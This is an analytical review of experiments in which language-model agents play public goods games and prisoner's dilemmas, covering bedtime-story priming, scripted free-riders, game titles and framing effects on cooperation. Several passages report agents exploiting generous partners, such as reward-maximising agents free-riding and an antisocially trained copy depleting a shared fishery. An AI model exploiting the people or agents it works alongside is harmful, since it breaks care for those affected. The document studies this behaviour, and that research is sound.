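The maxreward agents are the exception, earning 91 tokens when the formula predicts about 79 or 80. To earn that much, they must have given far less than the 48% they gave among themselves, probably between a tenth and a fifth of their tokens. Agents with no text seem to have increased their giving from 55% to around 64%, as conditional cooperators would with more generous partners. These are estimates from averages, and they assume that an agent's text did not affect how much its partners gave.

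### What the mixed groups contained

Eight of the twelve texts were cooperation stories, so a typical group had two or three agents with such a story and one or two with a control text. If the four texts were always different, only a third of the groups included a maxreward agent. The experiment therefore compares groups that share a text with groups that combine encouraging, neutral and selfish texts, rather than comparing one shared story with several rival ones.

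A cleaner test would give each agent a different cooperation story. Großmann and colleagues leave this for future work, but they may already have some of the data. Of the 495 possible sets of four different texts, 70 contain only cooperation stories, so about 57 of the 400 games should have used such a set. If those groups contributed as much as groups that shared one story, agents would need only a cooperative story each, not the same one.

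The totals already suggest this. If a common story added something beyond its effect on each reader, the mixed groups should have contributed less than the average same-story group, and they did not. This is evidence against Harari's idea as applied to these agents, but it is not strong, because nobody told the agents in the same-story groups that they had a story in common.

### One agent that never contributes

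In the free-rider test, each group of four included a scripted agent that always contributed zero. The other three agents ran on Llama 3.1 and shared a text. The scores below count only those three, so a score of 1 would mean that they gave everything.

| Text | Four model agents | Three model agents and a free-rider | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoons | 0.91 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Turnip | 0.95 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
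| OldManSons | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.35 |
| Soup | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| nsCarrot | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| nsPlumber | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Peacemaker | 0.84 | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| Musketeers | 0.85 | 0.58 | −0.27 |
| Teamwork | 0.91 | 0.55 | −0.36 |
| Odyssey | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.16 |
| maxreward | 0.48 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| noinstruct | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 |

With one free-rider in the group, the cooperation stories scored between 0.55 and 0.72, and the controls between 0.49 and 0.60. The cooperation stories averaged 0.61 and the nonsense stories 0.60, compared with 0.86 and 0.69 without the free-rider. The free-rider removed nearly all the advantage of cooperation stories over nonsense, though both kinds of story still did better than no text.

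Spoons, Turnip and OldManSons remained the top three, and the two controls without a story remained at the bottom. The order in between changed a good deal, although Großmann and colleagues say that the relative ranking stayed broadly consistent. Teamwork, which had tied for third place, ended level with the Odyssey as the least effective of the ten stories.

The researchers take the lower scores as a sign that agents adapt to their partners rather than simply repeating a number. For comparison, suppose each of the three agents starts by giving 10 tokens and then matches the average that the other three players gave in the previous round. Because one of those players gives nothing, each agent's contributions would fall from 10 to 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0, for a score of 0.52. The agents with cooperation stories all gave somewhat more than that, and the Spoons agents gave much more.

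Despite the free-rider, the three OldManSons agents still gain slightly from cooperating with one another, because when all three contribute a token, each gets 1.125 back. At a score of 0.61, they would end with about 54 tokens each, compared with 50 if nobody gave anything. The free-rider would end with about 84.

But with a second free-rider, the two agents that kept contributing everything would finish with 37.5 tokens each, well below 50. With a multiplier of 1.5, full contributors must make up more than two-thirds of a group of any size to be better off than if nobody contributed. A group of 32 therefore needs at least 22 of them.

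### A conflict between the two tests

In mixed groups, the maxreward agents were almost free-riders, yet their partners seem to have kept giving. By the same formula, even a maxreward agent that contributed nothing could reach 90.87 tokens only if its partners gave at least 73% of their tokens. When grouped with the scripted free-rider, agents with the other eleven texts gave 59% on average. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because with around 133 maxreward agents, the standard error on the 73% is less than two percentage points.

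The timing of contributions might explain some of it. A maxreward agent that contributed a few tokens at the start and none later would give its partners less reason to hold back in the early rounds than a player who contributed nothing. But timing can explain only a little, because a maxreward agent that earned 90.87 can't have contributed more than about 7 of its 50 tokens, unless its partners gave more than they do among themselves.

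Another possible explanation is that the two sets of figures use different scales. In the May version, Großmann and colleagues say they adjusted the free-rider scores to count three agents instead of four. The October version has the same scores but gives only the general formula, which divides by all the agents. If the scores did include the free-rider, the three model agents gave about 78% on average, and most of the conflict disappears. But agents with no text would then have given more with a free-rider (65%) than without one (55%), which would be odd. The explicit statement in the May version is the better guide, although the raw data would settle the matter.

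It is also unclear what the agents could see. In the October version, they are promised "complete information" about all relevant contributions, not just the group's total. That would let them identify the free-rider.

Data on each agent's contribution in each round would resolve most of this. It would be useful to compare mixed groups that have exactly one maxreward agent with groups that have the scripted free-rider. If the maxreward agents gave in the early rounds and stopped in the later ones, their partners' giving should also fall in the later rounds. If they gave nothing from the first round and their partners still didn't react, something about the mixture of texts made those partners more tolerant.

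Such data would also show how long the exploitation would last. A score of 0.61 after five rounds could come from an agent that gives 10 tokens in the first round and about 5 in every later one, or from one whose contributions fall steadily towards zero. By round fifty, the first agent would still be giving away about half its tokens, while the second would have stopped long before. Contributions in human groups usually decline.

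Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, recorded play round by round. They formed groups of four from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The second is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Each group played a ten-round public goods game in which contributions doubled. The researchers ran each combination of models 100 times and did not tell the models how long the game would last. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at first and o1 20%. The o1 agents then became somewhat more cooperative and the GPT-4o agents much less so, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

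Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, which follows from the arithmetic. But groups with more o1 agents earned less. Groups of four o1 agents averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. Mixing reduced total cooperation here, but the payoffs from the story experiment show no sign of such a reduction.

### Generosity and exploitation in other experiments

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. By that standard, story-primed agents are at best partly robust, because they gave less when grouped with the scripted free-rider but still gave more than half their tokens.

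Newer models differ widely on this. In one of their tests, Huynh and colleagues seated a model beside five scripted partners that never contributed, which put the target out of reach. Each player had 40 units. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave between 8 and 14 units while the outcome was still formally open, and almost nothing afterwards. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave 18 to 20 units before that point and another 11 or 12 after it, when no belief about their partners could justify the expense. (The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this may be bad arithmetic.)

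Prosocial training does not guarantee good judgement about partners either. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI systems as mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. The copies then decided how much of $10 to send to another player, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. The prosocial copies, trained on the descriptions of helpful users, sent nothing after seeing three exchanges in which this player had exploited others, but sent $4.30 after seeing ten, even though the extra exchanges were further reason not to trust the player.

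How much damage one free-rider does depends on the game. In the public goods game, every agent gets 10 new tokens each round, so a free-rider can't ruin the others' prospects. Kumar and colleagues also used a simulated fishery, where the damage carries over to later months. Five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubles every month up to that limit, so a catch of 10 tons each keeps the lake full. Groups of five ordinary agents lasted the full twelve months. When one copy trained on the antisocial documents replaced an ordinary agent, it caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month. None of the 15 groups with such an agent reached month twelve, and they survived 3.7 months on average.

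Cooperation can be just as fragile when a group has a target to reach. In the games of Huynh and colleagues, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target by giving exactly their fair share. When the group included one Qwen3-235B agent, which usually gave nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

An agent that always gives has a more favourable effect on its group. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted one or two such agents in groups of ten. Without them, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One planted giver almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Hu and colleagues still report that the other agents free-rode, because the share of their expectations of the group that they matched with their own giving was lower than in groups without planted givers.

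That reading is too harsh, because planted givers raise the average that everyone else expects. Suppose an agent's nine partners are seven ordinary agents that give 50% and two planted agents that give everything. Their average is 61%, so an agent that also gives 50% falls 11 points short of an accurate forecast of its partners' giving, without having become any more selfish. Most agents went back to looking after themselves afterwards, in a single round with nine strangers and no planted givers, and that result is more telling.

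People may also replace generous agents with agents that earn more. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to write strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. It then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate the population, and total earnings were low. A user who saw the payoffs in mixed-story groups would have the same incentive to drop the fable.

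This does not happen in every game. When Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation within a single table of six, the model that gave least relative to its partners did best. But in a population of 30 that formed random tables, Gemini's strategy of giving exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk. Unlike an ordinary public goods game, this one sets a target that the table must reach. A free-rider that withholds the last few units can make the table miss it, and so often loses its own savings too.

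### Several pools at once

In October 2025, Großmann and colleagues added a game in which four agents belonged to overlapping pools. All four shared a global pool, and the researchers split them at random into two pairs, each with a local pool. Each agent had a total of 10 tokens a round for its two pools. The game lasted ten rounds instead of five. The researchers ran 10 same-story games per text and 100 mixed-story games.

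Each pool multiplied its contents by 1.5. A token in the global pool returned 0.375 to the giver, a net loss of 0.625. A token in a local pool returned 0.75 to the giver and 0.75 to the other member of the pair, so the giver lost only 0.25. An agent's choice of pool affected who benefited but not how much the four earned together, since the multiplier was the same.

In same-story groups, all eight cooperation stories produced higher collaboration scores than all four controls, a clearer separation than in the single-pool game. Agents with cooperation stories also put most of their tokens into the global pool. They chose the wider group when they could have been generous while giving up less, which is perhaps the best evidence in these experiments that the stories affected more than the size of the number an agent wrote down. But the agents may also have responded to the word "global", if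 the prompt used it, or to the pool's larger membership.

In mixed groups, the maxreward agents again earned the most and put less than 30% into the global pool. With most cooperation stories, agents put in about half and earned roughly 132 to 135 tokens. An agent would end with 100 tokens if nobody contributed and 150 if everybody gave everything, so agents still cooperated in these groups.

Apart from maxreward, the ranking looks much less reversed than it did with one pool. Agents with the Peacemaker, Soup and Odyssey stories earned more than agents with no text, and nsCarrot came third from last. The 100 games included only about 33 agents per text, so small differences may be noise.

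The later poster adds three networks, each with ten agents and four pools. The "random bipartite" network has pools of 3, 5, 7 and 8, with members assigned at random. The "ring-lattice" arranges agents in a circle and groups neighbours into pools of 4 and 6. The "hub-spoke" network has one pool for all ten agents and smaller ones of 3, 4 and 6. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, an agent gets back 0.5 of each token it contributes to a pool of three, but only 0.15 in a pool of ten.

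Großmann and colleagues report that contributions formed local clusters on the ring and concentrated in the hub of the hub-spoke network, and that the stories' effect persisted in every network. The poster gives no scores or payoffs for these findings. It lists the newer Llama model and 100 games per story for each network, so its results for four agents with global and local pools may come from a new set of games.

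## Cooperative words and game titles, and whether their effect fades

In the bedtime-story experiment, cooperative words seemed to raise contributions even without a plot. A few months earlier, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had tested similarly small prompts in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*. They gave agents either a new title for the public goods game or three short sentences to read, and in both tests contributions varied widely with the wording. However, the effect of the titles shrank in a five-round game. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that priming fades, but the agents may simply have been adjusting to one another.

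### The Teamwork Game and the Taxation Game

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each agent had a private biography and a public one that the others could read. The four players went one at a time into a separate room and told a moderator agent how much they would contribute. The moderator then announced the payoffs. Every player started with $20, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6, so each dollar a player contributed returned 40 cents to that player.

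The title test consisted of ten one-round games. In each game, two players read in their private biographies that it was called the "Teamwork Game", and the other two read that it was called the "Taxation Game". On average, Teamwork agents gave more than 60% of their money and Taxation agents gave less than 40%. The title had shifted people's giving in the same direction, but by less.

The human benchmark comes from Eriksson and Strimling (2014), *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, in which the second game title was actually "The Paying Taxes Game". They asked 90 Americans to imagine playing with 100 units of money. On average, people said they would contribute 56.9 units under the teamwork title and 40.7 under the taxes title. Another 168 people played with money at stake, each with a one-in-ten chance of receiving their winnings. They contributed 58.6 and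 49.9 units, a difference of only about nine units that just missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.065).

The titles also changed what people expected from others. In the hypothetical games, participants who expected the same contributions from others gave about the same amount themselves, whichever title they had read. A title may therefore work through conditional cooperation, by suggesting how the other players will behave. Eriksson and Strimling caution that participants' own choices could instead have shaped their expectations, because people often predict what others will do from what they choose themselves.

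The title test had no untitled games for comparison. In another of Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, agents in untitled games who contributed in private gave about 35% of their $20, and about 39% in three-player games. Each average comes from only five games, but they suggest that the word "Taxation" made little difference and that "Teamwork" produced most of the gap between the two titles.

### Three sentences about unity or profit

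In the phrase test, each agent's private biography listed three sentences it had supposedly read before playing. Two agents in each group got sentences about unity, such as "we are family" and "mine is also yours". The other two got sentences about proportionality, the idea that people should receive in proportion to what they offer, such as "I want to profit" and "making a deal". Over ten one-round games, the unity agents gave about 65% of their money and the proportionality agents about 30%.

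The phrases come from *Morals Matter in Economic Games* (Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, 2013), which used them differently. The study flashed each phrase on a screen for 18 milliseconds at a time, too briefly for most of the 45 participants to identify any of the words. Each person then decided how much of €10 to set aside for a partner who might lose a dice throw. On average, people set aside €3.91 after the unity phrases and €3.09 after the others. That gap is 8% of the money, compared with 35% for the agents.

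The agents, however, read the phrases openly. "I want to profit" is close to a statement of the agent's goal, so the test partly resembles giving some agents a selfish instruction. Brodbeck and colleagues also ran a more open version, telling 75 people that the study was about either cooperative behaviour or individual profit. Gifts averaged €3.34 in the first group and €2.32 in the second, still a much smaller gap than the agents showed.

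Another flaw is that the unity agents were always Alice and Bob, who took the first two turns, and the proportionality agents were always Casey and David. Names and turn order probably can't explain a gap of 35 points, but shuffling them would have removed the doubt.

### Convergence over five rounds

Sreedhar and colleagues then ran ten five-round games, again with two Teamwork and two Taxation agents in each. Teamwork agents gave 75% in the first round and 55% in the fifth, while Taxation agents went from 30% to 45%, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 10.

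The researchers had expected this because of a human experiment on price competition. Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero-Cosano (2015), in *The effect of priming in a Bertrand competition game*, changed the instructions to emphasise either winning the market or the winner's earnings, and found that the effect on prices faded over time. Sreedhar and colleagues add that the usual decline in contributions in public goods games can't explain their result, because the Taxation agents' went up. They are right, but conditional cooperation could explain both changes.

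A Teamwork agent in these groups has two partners who give little, and a Taxation agent has two who give a lot. Suppose the titles never lose any of their effect on the first move, and that each agent then moves a quarter of the way towards the other three players' average after every round:

next contribution = 0.75 × (own last contribution) + 0.25 × (average of the other three)

Starting from the observed first round, this rule gives the following percentages.

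| Round | Teamwork agents | Taxation agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 30 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 46 |
| 5 | 57 | 48 |
| 5, observed | 55 | 45 |

The rule comes within three points of both final figures. The weight of a quarter was chosen to fit, but it is modest. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told agents what the rest of their group would contribute and measured how much their own contributions changed. For each extra token from the others, a medium-sized Qwen 2.5 model contributed about 0.25 to 0.34 more tokens, and the largest contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more. Nobody has published the same measurement for GPT-4o mini in these games, but its agents could work out what their partners gave from the announced payoffs.

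The Taxation agents' final figure of 45% also fits poorly with the idea that the title's effect faded. Sreedhar and colleagues treat 50% as the unprimed level because people contribute about that much, but their own untitled agents gave only 35% to 39%. If the title's effect had merely worn off, the Taxation agents should have risen to about that level and no further. This evidence is suggestive, not decisive, because the untitled games lasted only one round.

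Players carried their winnings into the next round, which complicates both explanations. Based on first-round averages, a Taxation agent started the second round with $30.80 and a Teamwork agent with $21.80. In one-round games where everyone had the same amount, agents gave 39% when they had $20 and 63% when they had $80, so Taxation agents may have given a larger share because they had become richer.

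The agents may not have given a larger share of their money over time. The paper reports fifth-round contributions as percentages of the "initial endowment". If that means the original $20, a Taxation agent's contribution rose from $6 to $9 while its money grew to about $57, assuming steady changes from round to round. The share it gave would then have fallen from 30% to about 16%.

### Giving everyone the same title

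Researchers could separate fading from conditional cooperation by giving all four players the same title, so that no agent meets a partner with a different one. They would run many rounds, reset everyone's money each round, and include untitled groups for comparison. If the titles' effect fades, cooperation in both the Teamwork and Taxation groups should approach the level in the untitled groups. If agents are matching their partners, the Teamwork and Taxation groups should keep cooperating at different levels.

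Both processes might operate at once. A further set of games in which agents learn nothing about each other's contributions would show how much the effect fades without influence from partners.

If a title's effect fades in agents, the explanation would also have to differ from the one for people, because the title presumably stays in the prompt throughout. The record of play beside it grows, however, and might weaken the title's effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies the number of past rounds that agents can see, from none to 80, in four social dilemmas, and links longer recall to weaker cooperation. Adding titles to such games would show whether their effect lasts longer when agents see less history.

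The same-story groups in the bedtime experiment come close to this design, and the best full stories kept contributions high through all five rounds.

### Evidence from longer games

Teo ran a larger version of the same-prompt design, with groups of four identical agents playing for ten rounds. The prompt called the players teammates, described them as competing with rivals, or used neutral wording. Across 360 combinations of wording, model size and other settings, the wording had no significant overall effect on the first contribution, the average over the last five rounds or the rate of decline, so there was no overall effect that could fade. But the models differed, with larger ones making lower first contributions under the competitive wording.

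Contributions in these groups stayed flat or rose at every model size, while those of the human comparison group fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo takes this as a sign that the agents don't revise their beliefs about others during play. But identical agents have little to revise, so conditional cooperators in a same-prompt group would also keep their contributions flat. For example, if they all start at 12 tokens and match one another, they all stay at 12.

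Other evidence suggests that a prompt can have a stronger effect when an agent's partner has the same prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two descriptions of the same strategic character in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. When two GPT-5.2 agents shared a description, they cooperated 98% of the time with one wording and 23% with the other, a gap of 75 percentage points. Against four scripted opponents, the gap averaged 27 points. The gap was also larger between matched agents for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

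This is roughly what we would expect if agents respond to their partners, since two agents that start out cooperating give each other reasons to continue. Some scripted opponents, by contrast, always made the same move, whatever the agent did. Ye and colleagues varied the agents' characters here rather than the title. Rewording the game itself had a smaller effect, 3 to 19 points depending on the model.

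Past rounds of play can also influence an agent more than a word in its prompt. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) compares how much a group label and the history of past rounds affect how strongly agents favour their own group. History had two to three times the effect of the label, and its effect grew as the number of rounds rose from 0 to 20. In some models the effect reached its maximum after two rounds, while in others it was still changing after ten.

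That influence may not last once agents lose the record of earlier play. When Hu and colleagues gave agents only a summary of their beliefs for the final game with strangers, having played with partners who always gave made no significant difference.

Two further experiments give partial evidence on how long a prompt's effect lasts. In *SODE* (2026), a prompt that emphasised the long term raised cooperation and delayed its collapse in Qwen, but the effect was weaker and less consistent in Llama. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) found that a framing effect shrank with each later request, but the requests always came in the same order, so the later ones may have been harder to accept. None of these experiments measures how many rounds a cooperative title's effect lasts by comparing same-title groups with untitled ones.

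### Priming or familiar results

GPT-4o mini's training data probably includes descriptions of many public goods experiments, so an agent told that it is in the "Teamwork Game" might contribute more because it has learned how such experiments turn out. Sreedhar and colleagues designed the phrase test and the five-round test to rule this out. They took the unity phrases from a different game and the expectation that the effect would fade from price competition, so no single paper on the public goods game contained the results that the model could repeat.

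That makes word-for-word recall less likely, but the tests are less novel than they seem. Drouvelis and colleagues had already found that cooperative words raised people's contributions in a public goods game, and Sreedhar and colleagues cite that experiment. The model also didn't need to know any particular study, because it is easy to guess that a character who has just read "we are family" is supposed to be generous.

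Sreedhar and colleagues also cite work in which a language model's predictions of social science results correlated with the real results at 0.85 for published studies and 0.90 for unpublished ones. The result for unpublished studies counts against simple memorisation. But the work also shows that models are good at guessing how people will behave, so an agent could act like a primed person by guessing what one would do. The exaggerated effects fit this explanation, and Sreedhar and colleagues warn in their discussion of limitations that simple priming in role-play often produces caricatures.

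Counterintuitive results would make a better test. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which calling the game a "community experiment" raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word *Gemeinschaft* has worse associations there. If an agent playing a German followed only the word's friendly sound, it would contribute more. An agent that contributed less might be responding to the word's associations or repeating the experiment's result, so researchers would also need to test words with similar associations that no one has tried in a game.

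Failed replications offer another approach. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Belaus, Reyna and Freidin, 2018) repeated a 2003 experiment with a larger sample. In the original, priming had a stronger effect on people who first described what kind of situation they were in, but the replication did not reproduce this pattern. If agents showed it anyway, they would be matching the published claim, or a common intuition about people, more closely than people's behaviour.

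## The same payoffs told as different stories

Besides telling players an unrelated bedtime story or adding a short title to the rules, experimenters can turn the whole game into a story, so that a choice between two letters becomes a choice between two business strategies or two arms policies. If the payoffs stay the same, a player who cares only about payoffs should choose the same way in every setting, but people often don't. Some language models have changed their choices far more than people do, while others hardly change them.

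### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. The two players choose at the same time, and one version has these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 points each | 2 for you, 10 for the other |
| You defect | 10 for you, 2 for the other | 3 points each |

Defecting earns you 10 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if they defect, so you earn more by defecting whatever they do. Two players who reason this way get 3 points each, when they could have had 5 by both cooperating. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs rank as follows, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma resembles a public goods game with two players who must contribute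 everything or nothing.

For *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. The American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the community name, according to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*. People who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the name's effect, and predictions based on the players' reputations failed to separate cooperators from defectors.

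Eriksson and Strimling mention a similar result from 1974, when people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining". They also note that the names in the 2004 experiments seem to have changed what players expected of each other, as the titles did in their own experiment. If a name works only through such expectations, it should stop mattering to a player who already knows what the other did. The effect did disappear when players moved one after the other in a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

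The community name doesn't always produce more cooperation either. In the repeated game of *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed significantly more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs about each other, so the name seems to have affected contributions through those beliefs. Perhaps these players thought of Wall Street as a place where people invest.

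Players can also supply their own story when the experimenter doesn't give them one. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* describes how Orma people in Kenya recognised a public goods game as *harambee*, a similarly structured local institution for the welfare of the group. A description meant to be neutral may therefore still suggest a story to the person or model reading it.

### Chief executives and friends

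Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested how the setting of a game affects the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. They wrote five settings: a summit between two countries, a meeting between the chief executives of two firms, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between teammates who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. Every setting ended in a one-off choice between "C" and "D", and the prompt always listed the payoffs in points.

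The researchers combined each setting with four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the snowdrift game, also known as chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so the best move is the opposite of the other player's. In the stag hunt, the best move is the same as the other player's. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Each model answered 300 times for every combination of setting and game.

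Lorè and Heydari published the results as bar charts. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off those charts, so the following figures are approximate.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, business | Llama 2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
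| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% | 32% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% | 34% | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% | 34% | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 prisoner's dilemmas set in a business meeting between chief executives and in about 296 of the 300 set between friends. In the business meeting, its choices depended entirely on the payoffs, going from no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to full cooperation in the prisoner's delight. Between friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, whatever the payoffs.

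In the published version of the study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) nevertheless conclude that the game affects GPT-4's choices more than the setting does. This is true on average, but the average depends on which settings they chose. In four of the five, the prompt gives the agent a self-interested goal, such as profit, promotion or national advantage, and GPT-4 played those four fairly similarly. If three settings had been about friends and two about business, the same analysis might well have found that the setting mattered more.

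The models also had no opportunity to reason before answering. The researchers told them to think step by step but to answer with only a single letter, and capped replies at 50 tokens for the GPT models and 8 for Llama 2. The results therefore show a model's first reaction to a story and a set of payoffs, which may differ from what the model would choose after working through the numbers.

### What else the friends story changed

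The two stories differ in their setting, the players' goals and what the points mean. In the business version, the agent's "ultimate goal" is the largest profit for its firm, and it learns that its counterpart wants the same. In the friends version, the agent's goal is to pick the code of conduct that is best for the friendship and fits its own values, and it learns that its friend also wants to preserve the friendship. The points measure profit in the business version and are a "subjective score" in the friends version.

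GPT-4 may therefore have been following instructions. A person given the business prompt would be doing the job badly if they cooperated, and a person given the friends prompt would arguably be doing it badly if they defected. The friends prompt's payoffs are also hard to take literally, because the prompt says points measure what is good for the friendship but awards the most points for betraying the friend. GPT-4 followed the description of the friendship rather than the payoffs.

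In the other settings, the stated goal and the topic seem to have mattered more than whether the players were on the same side. GPT-4 and Llama 2 cooperated less in the teammate setting than in the environmental one. The teammates work together, but they barely know each other, and the prompt tells each to seek their own promotion. The environmental players lead competing companies but count their public image as part of their payoff. A better test, which Lorè and Heydari did not run, would swap the goals, so that friends want the most points for themselves and chief executives want to preserve a partnership.

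Concern for the pair's total score doesn't explain GPT-4's choices very well either. Two cooperators get 10 points between them, but a cooperator and a defector get 12. An agent trying to maximize the total should therefore defect if it is more than 75% sure that its friend will cooperate. GPT-4 cooperated almost every time, which looks more like a rule about how friends treat each other, or a preference for equal shares.

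When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain one of these choices, it described 5 points each as the best mutual outcome and wrote that cooperating would show trust. It also gave the fact that the game was played only once as a reason to cooperate, since there would be no later chance to put things right. In game theory, that is a reason to defect, because a defector faces no retaliation. Lorè and Heydari warn against assuming that such explanations match what happens inside the model. These explanations also came from separate runs in which the model could reason at length.

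GPT-4 also tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma, even the stag hunt. The researchers suggest this is because the prisoner's dilemma is more common in its training data. Like the Orma players, GPT-4 linked the rules to something familiar, but it often picked the wrong game.

### A score for robustness to the story

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a score for how well a model's choices hold steady when only the story changes. An agent scores 1 if it cooperates equally often in both stories, and 0 if it always cooperates in one and never in the other. The score equals 1 minus the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For two stories and two possible moves, the formula is

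score = 1 − [H(m) − (H(b) + H(f)) ÷ 2]

Here b is the cooperation rate in the business story, f is the rate in the friends story, and m is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is:

H(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 1 for an agent that cooperates half the time.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two stories an agent reads, and you see only the agent's choice. The part in square brackets is the average amount of information this choice gives you about which story the agent read. It ranges from 0 bits, when you learn nothing, to 1 bit, when you know the story for certain.

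These are the calculations for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the business story, b | 0.087 | 0 |
| Cooperation in the friends story, f | 0.323 | 0.987 |
| Average, m | 0.205 | 0.4935 |
| H(b) | 0.426 | 0 |
| H(f) | 0.908 | 0.100 |
| H(m) | 0.732 | 1.000 |
| Information about the story, in bits | 0.065 | 0.950 |
| Score | 0.94 | 0.05 |

You can almost always tell which story GPT-4 was given from one of its choices, but you can infer little from one choice by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 still cooperated nearly four times as often between friends as between chief executives. Its score is close to perfect, at 0.94, because the score falls only as single choices reveal more about the story, and a low cooperation rate can multiply without lowering it much.

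A model can also get a high score by ignoring the game. An agent that always defects or always cooperates scores exactly 1. Much of GPT-3.5's score comes from defecting most of the time in every game, including the prisoner's delight, where defecting always earns fewer points than cooperating. One of its explanations included the claim that 2 points was more than 3. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep robustness separate from strategic skill. They sketch a second measure, of how strongly a model responds to payoffs, but don't report results for it. The business column in the earlier table gives a rough version of this measure. GPT-4's cooperation rate rose by 100 percentage points from the prisoner's dilemma to the prisoner's delight, while GPT-3.5's rose by only 10.

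*Same Game, Different Story* contains no new model runs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed the old charts, and their confidence intervals don't account for errors in reading them. They also shrank every effect by 30% as a cautious test, which makes the models look steadier than they do in the charts. The published scores, averaged over the four games, are 0.97 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for Llama 2, but would be about 0.95, 0.50 and 0.62 without the shrinking. The paper offers a way to measure the problem but no evidence about models released since 2023.

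### Stories about serious risks, with and without numbers

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a known game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, and a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast sped up deployment.

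Copies of the same model played both sides, and the researchers counted a result as socially optimal if it gave the highest total payoff. Across all the games and 15 models, 61% of results were socially optimal. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases on average.

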